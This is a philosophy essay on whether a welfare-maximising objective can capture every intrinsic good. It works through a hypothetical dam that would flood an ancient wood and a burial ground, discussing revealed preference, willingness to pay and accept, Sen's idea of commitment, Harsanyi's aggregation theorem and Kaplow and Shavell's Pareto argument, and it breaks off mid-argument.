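# Welfare maximisation, value pluralism and the role of deliberation in identifying intrinsic goods

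## The question and the concepts it depends on

Philosophers in value theory, the study of what is good and why, have long disagreed about how many kinds of thing are good for their own sake. Some hold that only welfare is, so an event matters only insofar as it makes someone's life go better or worse. Many economists work as if this were true and estimate welfare from what people prefer, choose or pay. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic goods. Some of them add that people cannot identify these goods from choices and prices, and have to put them into words and argue about them in assemblies, juries and legislatures.

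Suppose a regional government is considering a dam that would supply electricity to a town of 10,000 people. The reservoir would flood a valley with an ancient wood and an old burial ground that holds the ancestors of 200 living people. The official in charge wants a complete account of the losses. Some are easy to list, such as the descendants' grief, the walks people could no longer take, and the animals that would drown. Other possible losses are harder to classify. Someone might say that losing such an old wood would still be bad after the official had counted every effect on people and animals. Someone else might say that the living owe the dead an undisturbed grave. Are these further losses, or has the official already counted them among the effects on people and animals?

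### Good for its own sake, and good for someone

If someone asks why electricity is good, one answer is that it heats houses. If they then ask why warm houses are good, the answer may be that people are comfortable in them. The chain has to stop at an intrinsic good, something whose goodness does not come from anything further along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea with a similar chain of questions. Something that is good only for what it leads to is an instrumental good. The electricity is plainly instrumental, and so is the timber in the wood. The argument over the valley is about whether the wood and the graves are more than instrumental goods.

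Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, adopts the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's point that people fail to separate two distinctions when they call value "intrinsic": whether a thing has its value in itself or from elsewhere, and whether we value it as an end or as a means. The burial ground's value depends on a relation to the dead, since an identical field with nobody's ancestors under it would not be worth the same. Yet the descendants do not treat the field as a means to anything. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue in *A Distinction in Value* that this combination is coherent, and that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of how it relates to other things. The burial ground can therefore be an "intrinsic good" in the broad sense of being good for its own sake.

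Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. This differs from other kinds of goodness. Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, one can accept that a villain's health is good for him while denying that it is a good thing that he is healthy. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, draws similar distinctions in ordinary talk. A dam that holds water is good of its kind, cheap power is good for the townspeople, and someone who says it is simply good that the old wood exists uses the word in a third sense, which Korsgaard calls "just-plain-good".

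Most philosophers sort theories of welfare into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against that division and proposes a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. For them, the loss of the valley consists of grief, missed enjoyment and animal suffering, and a descendant abroad who never hears about the flood loses nothing. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you a lifetime of whatever experiences you most valued, without your knowing you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests that people want to do things, not only feel as if they had done them. Crisp thinks philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly on this basis. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure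 from activities they believe are worthwhile in themselves, so the belief is useful even if it is false.

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, a person is better off when what she prefers is the case. On this view the descendant abroad does lose something, whether or not she knows it, because she wanted the graves left alone and they are under forty metres of water. The theory has difficulty with preferences that seem worthless to satisfy. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a strong desire for the next dose. If more satisfied desires always meant a better life, everyone would have reason to become addicted. Defenders reply by giving priority to preferences about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the preferences a person would have with full information. Neither reply removes the problem raised by John Rawls's example of a brilliant,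 fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass. Some people accept that counting grass is the best life for her. Crisp's more basic objection is that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, while the theory makes its value depend on their wanting it.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life go better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. They could say that the flood deprives the descendants of a tie to their own past, even those who don't care about it. This view is open to the charge of élitism, and some theorists respond with a hybrid, in which the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

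None of the three theories counts the loss of the wood in itself as a loss of welfare. The trees may be an exception, since Crisp leaves conceptual room for the idea that a plant's life can go well for the plant. If trees have welfare, part of the loss of the wood is a welfare loss, though the theories would still not count the wood's age and rarity.

### From welfare to an objective

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state of the world depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defined it in these terms, with "utility" as his word for welfare. In symbols, if $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ are the welfare levels of the $n$ individuals in a state $x$, a welfarist holds that

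$$G(x) = f(u_1(x), \ldots, u_n(x)),$$

and leaves open what $f$ is. Utilitarians fill in the rest. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, take utilitarianism apart into welfarism, the claim that $f$ is a plain sum, and the claim that one should choose actions by the goodness of what results, which for a utilitarian means making the sum as large as possible.

A hypothetical example shows how independent these parts are. Suppose everyone's welfare is 50 before the dam is built, and none of the descendants lives in the town. The dam raises each townsperson's welfare to 51 and lowers each descendant's to 10. Total welfare rises from 510,000 to 512,000, so a utilitarian builds the dam. Sen mentions another welfarist rule, which judges a state by the welfare of its worst-off member. That figure falls from 50 to 10, so anyone who follows this rule doesn't build the dam.

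Both of them have looked only at the same 10,200 numbers, so if the ancient wood were replaced by a ten-year-old pine plantation and the numbers stayed the same, both would have to call the loss exactly as bad as before. This is the commitment at issue in the valley, and it has little to do with adding. Much of the criticism of utilitarianism is about the sum. In Sen's best-known example, a disabled man gets half as much welfare out of any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does, so a utilitarian would give him less money. One can accept that criticism in full, change $f$, and still give the wood no weight apart from its effect on welfare. Sen and Williams put the general point in terms of information. Adopting a moral principle means ruling certain facts out of consideration, and a welfarist rules out every fact about a state except how well each individual in it fares.

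An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome the score that a decision-maker, or a machine, tries to make as high as possible. The utilitarian's objective function is the sum of welfare. But an objective function need not be welfarist. The official could maximise

$$\sum_i u_i + kA,$$

where $A$ is the area of ancient woodland left standing and $k$ is the amount of welfare that one hectare is worth. So an argument against welfarism is not yet an argument against maximising. It does leave the official with the awkward job of finding $k$.

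### Choice, preference, welfare and value

In practice, nobody observes welfare directly. Crisp explains that economists moved from pleasure to preferences because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare between them, whereas choices can reveal preferences and the amount people would pay can help to measure them. On this approach, the analyst sees a choice, infers a preference, treats its satisfaction as welfare, and treats welfare as the value of the outcome. Each step relies on a substantive claim that could be false.

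Suppose a descendant who is deep in debt signs away her objection to the dam for a cash payment. Her choice shows which of two offers she took under pressure from creditors, but not whether she prefers the dam to the graves in any sense that matters. Or suppose a townsman votes against the dam out of respect for other people's dead. If he wins, he gets what he prefers but pays more for electricity, and it would be odd to insist that his own life has gone better as a result. Even Ng (1990), who defends welfarism, holds in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* that preferences and welfare diverge, and argues that a utilitarian should then go by welfare. The defender of the wood rejects the last step, from welfare to value.

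Sen and Williams trace some of the confusion to the word "prefer", which can mean picking a thing or being better off with it. Economists define utility by choice and then treat it as a measure of well-being. This relies on an empirical assumption about how people choose, and Sen and Williams considered the evidence for it inconclusive at best. They also object to inferring value from choice. "Whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to the question of what to choose, but answering "whatever I would choose" when asked what is most valuable leaves the word "valuable" with no meaning.

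Sen and Williams also distinguish the claim that nothing is valuable unless somebody wants it from the claim that things are valuable in proportion to how much people want them. A person could accept the first claim about the burial ground but reject the second, giving the wishes of 200 descendants more weight than their intensity alone would justify. Sen and Williams count even this as a rejection of welfarism.

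### One value or several

Value monists hold that there is one basic value, and value pluralists that there are several, none reducible to another. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. Foundational pluralists think that values are plural at the most basic level, while non-foundational pluralists think that people choose between plural values, each of which matters because it contributes to something more basic. If the official files the case under "energy", "heritage" and "woodland", and believes that each heading matters because it makes lives more pleasant, then the official is a pluralist about the headings but a monist at the basic level. Almost everybody accepts non-foundational pluralism, so the disagreement is about whether values are plural at the foundation. G. E. Moore believed in a single, simple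 property of goodness, which many different things have in different amounts. Judith Jarvis Thomson found this preposterous, because she thought that a good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways and share no further goodness.

Pluralism differs from relativism, which holds, roughly, that one system of values is as correct as another. A pluralist says that several values are real, and can say just as firmly that other supposed values are not. Weinstock (1998) writes in *Moral pluralism* that there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist can weigh electricity against the graves and give no weight to the spiteful pleasure a neighbour would take in seeing the graves flooded.

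Nor is pluralism the observation that people disagree. A town of 10,000 convinced hedonists could quarrel bitterly about the dam because they made different forecasts of how much pleasure it would bring, and only one value would be in play. Mason makes the same point when she says that conflicts arising from ignorance or irrationality give no reason to posit plural values. In the other direction, a hermit who lives by the river, wants electric light and loves the wood may face a conflict of values with nobody around to disagree with. (Political philosophers use "pluralism" for yet another thing, a view about how far governments may restrict people who live by different values. Some defend it by appeal to plural values, but it doesn't require them.)

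A utilitarian can also be a pluralist. "Well-being" may name a group of different things, as "furniture" does, in which case the claim that only well-being matters is monist in name only. Mason lists several ways to combine the two positions. John Stuart Mill, on one reading, thought that intellectual pleasures were a different good from bodily pleasures, not more of the same one. Sen proposed a "vector view" of utility, which accounts for differences in quality as well as quantity. Anyone who combines utilitarianism with an objective list of irreducibly different goods is also both a welfarist and a pluralist, but must combine knowledge, friendship and the other goods within each life before adding up the lives.

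Moore held the reverse combination of views. He was a monist about goodness, but he thought "good for me" added nothing to "good", which leaves no separate notion of welfare to maximise. Welfarism is therefore compatible with plural values, and refuting it would not show that values are plural at the foundation. Writers on both sides tend to treat the disputes over welfarism and pluralism as one.

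### Three separate questions

Asking whether a welfare objective can take account of everything good in itself raises at least three questions. Are there intrinsic goods other than welfare? Can a single function rank plural goods, or are some incommensurable, so that two options can be neither equally good nor one better than the other? And do people have to identify these goods by collective deliberation, exchanging reasons under agreed rules before reaching a joint judgement?

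An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A traditional hedonist says that only welfare counts, that its sum ranks everything, and that a competent statistician could calculate it. Moore thought that many things besides pleasure are good, but that we compare them by the amount of goodness each has and recognise goodness by intuition, which a person can exercise alone. James Griffin confined himself to welfare but saw plural goods within it. He argued that we can place them on one scale, their worth to a person's life, without treating that worth as a further value above them.

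Isaiah Berlin gave up on a complete ranking of goods because he thought that goods such as liberty and equality conflict at the deepest level, and that reasoned choice between them may sometimes be impossible. Thomas Nagel was more hopeful about such conflicts. He relied on judgement, the practical wisdom that Aristotle described, which people exercise in particular decisions instead of stating as general principles. But one person can have practical wisdom, so anyone who argues from plural values to the need for a citizens' assembly has to explain why the official could not leave the decision about the dam to a wise judge.

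A welfarist may need institutions more than that step suggests. Many utilitarians count only "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. Sen and Williams point out that finding out what these are takes institutions, and that the institutions will form and alter the preferences they were set up to discover. An official who cared only about the welfare of the 10,000 and the 200 might still have to bring them together to learn what they wanted, and some of them would probably want something different afterwards.

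## How choices and prices are turned into a measure of welfare

Economists who want to put a figure on a project like the dam start from what people do. If a townswoman buys an electric heater when she could have had a wood stove for the same price, they say she has revealed a preference for the heater. To describe all her choices by a single ranking, they need those choices to be consistent, and the usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* states that under this axiom, someone who has chosen $x$ when $y$ was available cannot, on another occasion, choose $y$ when $x$ is also available. If the townswoman meets this condition for every pair and every trio of options, she chooses as if from one complete ranking, in which placing $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ means placing $x$ above $z$. For a finite list of options, economists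 can then write down a utility function $u$, with $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when she ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$.

The numbers show only how she ranks the options. Giving the heater 2, the stove 1 and a cold house 0 represents her ranking as well as giving them 100, 1 and 0, so the size of the gap between two numbers means nothing, and neither does a comparison with her neighbour's numbers. A utilitarian therefore cannot calculate total welfare from choices alone. *Revisiting the history of welfare economics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa, 2020) describes how economists in the 1930s and 1940s stopped comparing utility between people and relied on rankings of this kind.

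Even applying the consistency condition requires some knowledge of motives. In an example of Sen's, a guest leaves the last apple on the table but would take that same apple if a second one lay beside it. The guest is being polite and is not confused, but these choices break the axiom. An economist can remove the violation by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two" as different options, but has to know why the guest held back to know that this is the right description.

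### Pounds paid and pounds accepted

To get from rankings to amounts, economists use money. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, set out the method for a person who has $a$ pounds and a quantity $b$ of some other good. If she gains an amount $z$ of the good, her willingness to pay is the $w$ that leaves her indifferent between

$$(a - w,\; b + z) \quad \text{and} \quad (a,\; b).$$

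If she loses some of the good, her willingness to accept is the payment that makes up for the loss. Like her willingness to pay for a gain, this sum would leave her as well off as she was before the change, and economists call both sums compensating variations. An equivalent variation is instead the sum that would be as good or bad for her as the change itself. It is the least she would accept to go without a project that benefits her, or the most she would pay to stop one that harms her. Classical cost-benefit analysis adds up one kind of variation or the other over everyone affected, and the project passes if the total is positive.

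Suppose the dam saves each of the 10,000 townspeople £600 after building costs. Because the gain is in money, the most they would pay for it equals the least they would accept to go without it, so the town gains £6 million on either measure. The 200 descendants would pay at most £2,000 each to save the burial ground (£0.4 million in total), but would accept no less than £50,000 each to lose it (£10 million in total). The dam produces a net loss of £4 million (6 − 10) if the official uses compensating variations, and should then be refused. It produces a net gain of £5.6 million (6 − 0.4) if the official uses equivalent variations, and should then be built.

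People's preferences are the same in both calculations, which differ in whether the descendants must pay to protect the graves or the town must pay for the descendants' consent. The official must therefore decide who is entitled to what before calculating anything, and the calculations don't help with that decision.

Some gap between the two sums is expected, because people's means limit what they can pay but not what they can demand. Surveys often find larger gaps than economists expected, which Weimer treats as a threat to the validity of benefit estimates. Some people also say that no sum would make up for a loss. Fleurbaey and Hammitt acknowledge that the compensating variation is then undefined, and set the problem aside. If even one of the 200 descendants gave this answer, the official could not calculate a total.

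The best-known defence of adding up these sums is the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in different versions in 1939. Kaldor asked whether the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The town could offer £6 million but would need to pay £10 million, so the dam fails his test. Hicks asked whether the losers could pay the gainers to give the project up. The descendants could offer £0.4 million but the town would want £6 million, so the dam passes. If the gainers did compensate the losers, nobody would be worse off and few people would object. But neither test requires the compensation to be paid, so an official who followed Hicks could flood the graves and give the descendants nothing.

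Equivalent variations can also favour both a change and its reversal. Suppose the official could later drain the valley and put everything back. The townspeople would pay £6 million to keep the dam, and the descendants would want £10 million to go without the restored burial ground, so equivalent variations favour draining by £4 million. They had favoured building by £5.6 million, so an official who followed them would build, drain and build again indefinitely. On these figures, an official who used compensating variations would leave in place whatever was already there.

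Fleurbaey and Hammitt give an example of the opposite pattern, in which compensating variations produce the cycle when just two people with identical tastes swap situations. Tibor Scitovsky had suggested approving a change only when both sums are positive. This rules out cycles between two situations, but Fleurbaey and Hammitt construct another cycle that passes through three. They conclude that such a criterion cannot be interpreted as maximising a social objective. A sum of willingness to pay can rank "dam" both above and below "no dam", which no objective function can do.

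### Weighting the pounds

Adding up pounds without weights gives everyone's pound the same weight. Richer people will generally give up more money for the same thing, so the total favours what they want. Some economists would therefore change the numeraire, the good in which they count gains and losses, from money to years of healthy life. Fleurbaey and Hammitt think this would instead be unfair to people with short life expectancies, who have fewer years to offer, and that the cycles would remain. Equal weights would make sense if the government had already distributed the numeraire in the best possible way, because a little more for one person would then be worth as much as a little more for another. That is at least imaginable for money, but governments don't redistribute years of life directly.

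Their own proposal starts from a social welfare function $W(U_1, \ldots, U_n)$, which is the welfarist's $f$ applied to measures of welfare that can be compared between people. For a change that is not too large,

$$\Delta W \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial U_i}\,\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial a_i}\, w_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the person's gain or loss in money. The first term is how much a little more welfare for that person adds to social welfare, and the middle term is the welfare they get from one more pound. A common shortcut is to set the weight on $w_i$ at one divided by the person's income. This follows if $W$ is the sum of everyone's welfare and welfare rises with the logarithm of income.

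Suppose the townspeople have incomes of £30,000 and a weight of 1, so their gain stays at £6 million. In the table, only the descendants' income changes, while their answers stay the same.

| Descendants' income | Weight | Loss, by the most they would pay | Loss, by the least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 2 | £0.8 million: build | £20 million: don't build |
| £30,000 | 1 | £0.4 million: build | £10 million: don't build |
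| £60,000 | 0.5 | £0.2 million: build | £5 million: build |

The weights can change the result, as they do in the last row if the official goes by what the descendants would accept. If the official goes by what they would pay, their weight must be above 15 to stop the dam, which means their incomes must be below £2,000 a year. In this example, which question the official asks the descendants matters much more than how rich they are.

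In principle a social welfare function shouldn't leave that choice open, because a descendant's loss of welfare is the same however it is expressed in money. If it is worth £2,000 by one method and £50,000 by the other, a pound must on average add 25 times as much to her welfare while the graves are intact as it does once they are under water. Differences in wealth explain little of this. For someone with £15,000 whose welfare rises with the logarithm of money, they account for a factor of about 2.4. The rest must arise because losing the graves changes how much money adds to her welfare, or because she doesn't treat the matter as a trade at all. A weight that depends only on income doesn't account for either possibility.

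Fleurbaey and Hammitt doubt that the official could avoid these judgements by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, because people use the satisfaction scale differently. In their example, Ann and Bob have the same preferences and swap situations. Ann's score goes from 6 to 7 and Bob's from 9 to 7, so total satisfaction falls from 15 to 14, although by their shared preferences they have only exchanged places. In Fleurbaey and Hammitt's view, there are no value-free weights. Someone has to choose a measure of welfare that works across people and decide how much priority the worse-off should get.

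The framework allows for almost any answer to those two questions but, as they say, not for considerations other than individual well-being. Better weights can make the official fairer to the descendants, but they can't account for any value the wood may have apart from individual well-being.

### Commitment

A descendant may turn down £49,000 because she expects her grief to outweigh the money, or because she thinks it wrong to sell her grandmother's grave, whatever the sale would do for her. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called the first motive sympathy and the second commitment. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is torture. Your concern is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if it makes you no worse off but you think the torture wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Commitment, Sen writes, "drives a wedge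 between personal choice and personal welfare". On Peacock's reading, the two differ in the reason for acting, not in the welfare a person expects, so a descendant who refuses on principle has acted from commitment even if she sleeps better afterwards.

Sen complained that economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He wanted a richer structure with metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. The descendant could rank the outcomes by her own comfort, by her family's interests and by what she owes the dead, and also have a view about which of these rankings ought to guide her. An observer can't learn all of this from her refusal of the money.

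Commitment can break either the link from choice to preference or the link from preference to welfare, depending on what "preference" means. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, considers three meanings. If a preference is a ranking by expected benefit to oneself, people by definition prefer what they believe is good for them, and a choice made from duty need not reveal a preference. In the everyday sense, people can do their duty against their preferences. Equating welfare with the satisfaction of preferences in this sense would imply that doing so always leaves them worse off, which Hausman thinks is too strong. He therefore uses the economists' sense, in which a preference is a total comparative evaluation that takes in everything the person cares about. In this sense, the descendant's refusal does express her preference, but that preference is not only about her own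 life.

If the £10 million includes commitments, an official who enters it as lost welfare treats a moral judgement about graves as a private injury. Leaving the commitments out would give a better estimate of welfare. But if the descendants are right about the graves, that estimate would leave out what they were right about.

### Mistakes, adaptation and distant matters

A person can also prefer something that is bad for her when she is thinking only of herself. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, gives the example of someone who wants a drink because she doesn't know it contains arsenic. Similarly, a townsman might support the dam because he wrongly believes it will stop the river flooding his house, though he has less at stake.

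Adaptation is harder to spot. People may get used to unfair conditions, as Backhouse and colleagues note, and stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a previous landowner had kept the descendants out of the valley for forty years, and many of them no longer cared about visiting. They would bid less to save the burial ground, and an official who took the bids at face value would let the old exclusion count in favour of the flood. An ageing runner who comes to prefer walking has also adapted, but nobody thinks his preference suspect. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what the descendants have missed, and one cannot rely on their present preferences for that.

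Some preferences are about things too remote to affect the person's life. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, and Parfit never hears of it. His preference was satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his own life went better. One remedy is to count only preferences about one's own life. This excludes the preference about the stranger, but it gives no clear answer about the graves, because part of that disagreement is whether a family's burial ground belongs to the lives of its living members.

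### Informed and laundered preferences

The usual fix is to count only informed or "true" preferences. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, counted the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. Robert Goodin called this sort of filtering "laundering preferences".

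Richard Brandt described a more detailed procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that a person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that would affect her desires, using the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt called this "value-free reflection" because nobody tells her what is worth wanting. In the passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it. Murphy also cites Peter Railton's variant, on which a person's good is what a fully informed version of herself would want her actual self to want. This change is useful because someone who knew everything about the valley would not want a guidebook, but might well want her ignorant self to have one. James Griffin counted desires that people form by appreciating the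 nature of what they desire.

At least one of these repairs, Harsanyi's ban on malice, clearly brings in a standard of value that does not come from people's choices. The neighbour who wants to see the graves flooded may be calm and well informed, and he would enjoy the sight. Harsanyi's reason for ignoring his wish was that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards other people. That may be an excellent reason, but it can't be found in the neighbour's choices, and it isn't a fact about how well his life goes.

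This is harder to say of the information requirement, and Brandt designed his procedure to avoid the charge. But an official has to decide how to present the facts. A descendant could look at a photograph of every headstone, or at a chemist's table showing how little remains of the bones. Both are accurate and relevant, and they may well change what she wants in different ways. An official who chooses the presentation that brings out what matters about the graves is already relying on a view of what matters. If the choice is left to chance, then chance determines which desires survive, and Rawls's grass-counter keeps her desire to count blades of grass. Brandt's defenders can accept that result, but they then have to explain why surviving the procedure makes a desire a guide to her good.

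Griffin gives up neutrality more openly in his version. A person arguably can't appreciate what friendship is without seeing why it is worth having. If so, informed preferences are a way of finding out what is good for people, which is close to the objective-list view.

Informed preferences are also difficult to use in practice, because nobody observes them and an analyst has to work out what people would have chosen if they had not made certain mistakes. *Rational benefit assessment for an irrational world* takes fully informed, rational and self-interested choice as the reference point, and warns agencies against overriding consumers in one setting because researchers found errors in another. It also recommends that agencies correct people who overestimate a risk as well as those who underestimate one. This advice is sensible for health risks, where an analyst can compare what people believe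 with an estimate of the true probability, but I know of no comparable figure for what a burial ground is worth.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept that welfare is not preference satisfaction. They defend the economists' practice on the weaker ground that preferences can be evidence of welfare, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch breaks this condition into three assumptions: that people have true beliefs about the alternatives, are competent judges of what is good for them, and choose with their own well-being in mind.

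To check these assumptions, an economist needs some notion of what is good for people. Hausman thinks economists can rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, without waiting for philosophers to agree on a theory. This seems right for the townspeople. They know what electricity is for and buy it for themselves, so £600 each is decent evidence of what they would gain. The descendants may know just as well what they would lose, but those who refuse to sell on principle are not choosing with their own well-being in mind, so their £50,000 is weak evidence of a loss of welfare. The £2,000 is hardly better evidence, because it may reflect the same principle and also depends on what they can afford.

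Hersch objects that the platitudes support other measures equally well, including life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When the measures disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to favour preferences. If a survey a year after the flood found the descendants as satisfied with their lives as before, the official would have a loss of £10 million measured by preferences and no loss measured by life satisfaction. A defender of preferences could say that people know details of their own lives that surveys miss. That is a good argument for relying on preferences about heaters, but it doesn't show that a refusal to sell a grave is about the seller's own life. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise argues that the evidential defence does not yet fully solve the problem, because its proponents still have to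 show that preferences are reliable evidence.

Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, describes how a measure of welfare can mislead. An evaluator believes that welfare is one thing, $x$, but for practical reasons measures another, $y$, assuming that the two rise and fall together. If they don't, a policy can raise $y$ while lowering $x$, and the evaluator will recommend it as an improvement in welfare. The figures for $y$ would not reveal the mistake, so an official who relies on them needs some other way of finding out how people's lives are going.

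## The case for counting only welfare

Suppose the official solves the measurement problem and learns exactly how well each of the 10,200 lives would go with and without the dam. A welfarist would say that nothing else affects which outcome is better, and can appeal to a widespread intuition and two mathematical results to support this claim.

### Better or worse for someone

The intuition is that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. The philosopher Larry Temkin, who rejects this idea, called it "the Slogan". Its best-known use is against the view that inequality is bad in itself. After the dam, the townspeople are at 51 and the descendants at 10. Suppose a storm wrecks the turbines and brings every townsperson down to 10, while the descendants gain nothing. The inequality has gone, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the storm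 improved things in at least one respect. But it is hard to see how, since nobody gained anything. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

Egalitarians usually reply that the storm made things better in one respect and much worse overall. Temkin also attacked the Slogan directly. If the wicked did better than the saintly in the afterlife, many people would think this bad in one respect, even if the saints were no worse off because of it. Parfit's own work raises another difficulty. Suppose a couple could have a child now who would suffer from a painful illness, or wait and have a different, healthy child. If they don't wait, the ill child is no worse off, because she would otherwise never have existed. Most utilitarians still say it would be better to wait. Welfarists therefore have good reason to limit the Slogan to cases like the dam, where the same people exist either way.

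Even with that limit, the Slogan differs from welfarism. A rule could score each state of two people by adding their welfare levels and subtracting twice the gap between them. Levels of 51 and 10 would score 61 − 82 = −21, while levels of 10 and 10 would score 20. Anyone who used this rule would judge the storm an improvement, even though the rule depends only on welfare. The levelling-down objection therefore applies to some welfarists too.

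The Slogan, when applied to the wood, nearly restates the welfarist's conclusion. Someone who thinks that a world without people would be better with the wood in it will not accept the Slogan as a premise. Welfarists need a premise that their opponents find harder to reject, and many have chosen the Pareto principle. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version, both based on what people prefer. Restated in terms of welfare, the weak version is that one state is better than another if everyone is better off in it. The strong version is that one state is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. A third principle, Pareto indifference, is that two states are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both.

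The weak version looks very modest. It does not apply to the dam as described so far, because the town gains and the descendants lose. Even Sen, who rejects the weak version as a universal rule, concedes there is something central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi used a Pareto principle to argue for utilitarianism. His argument concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method for assigning numbers to preferences. Suppose the townswoman gives 0 to a cold house and 10 to an electric heater. If she is indifferent between a wood stove for certain and a coin toss between the heater and the cold house, the stove gets 5. Unlike the numbers that economists infer from choices without risk, these reflect the size of the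 gaps between options.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the aggregation theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. It has three conditions:

- The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so one can represent it by averaging the value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
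- The same is true of the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each individual.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

Given these conditions, one can choose a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale $u_i$ for each person so that the overall value of a lottery $p$ is

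$$V(p) = \sum_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x).$$

Any other formula fails. Suppose, for example, that the official multiplied two people's utilities instead of adding them. The outcomes (10, 0) and (0, 10) would each score 0, so a coin toss between them would also score 0. But each person has an expected utility of 5 from the toss, the same as from the certain outcome (5, 5), so the third condition requires the toss and the certain outcome to be equally good. Multiplication scores the certain outcome 25 and the toss 0, while addition scores both 10.

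An egalitarian might well prefer the guaranteed equal split to a toss that will leave one of the two with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality of welfare for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third condition, which applies the Pareto principle to prospects before anyone knows the result.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They accepted the theorem but denied that its result is utilitarianism. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces Sen's criticism to the claim that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory yields only an ordering, while a utilitarian needs a scale on which differences in welfare are meaningful. Suppose two people could each have welfare of 0, 25 or 100, and that a certain 25 is exactly as good for either of them as a coin toss between 0 and 100. Their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities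 could then be 0, 5 and 10, the square roots of the welfare levels. Harsanyi's formula gives the states (25, 25) and (0, 100) the same total, 10, so they tie. A utilitarian who adds up welfare gets 50 and 100, and prefers the second state.

Greaves replies by asking where the 25 and the 100 came from. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one particular scale, so Harsanyi could not have confused his own quantity with an established one. He proposed a way of fixing the scale and then showed that utilitarianism is true on that scale. She considers the dispute semantic.

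Whoever is right, the wood itself does not count, because the sum of welfare and the sum of its square roots both depend on welfare alone. Harsanyi had already excluded the wood in the first sentence of his third condition, which makes the states with and without it equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. His theorem is therefore an argument about how to combine people's welfare, for people who already think that nothing else counts. The defender of the wood rejects Pareto indifference but may still accept the weak Pareto principle. Two Harvard law professors, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, set out to show that this combination is unstable.

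### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, start with a social welfare function $W$ that gives a real number to every complete description of the world. Suppose $W$ is not a function of people's utilities alone. Then there must be two states $x$ and $y$ such that

$$u_i(x) = u_i(y) \text{ for every person } i, \quad \text{but} \quad W(x) > W(y).$$

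If there were no such pair, anyone who knew the utilities could work out the score, and $W$ would be welfarist after all.

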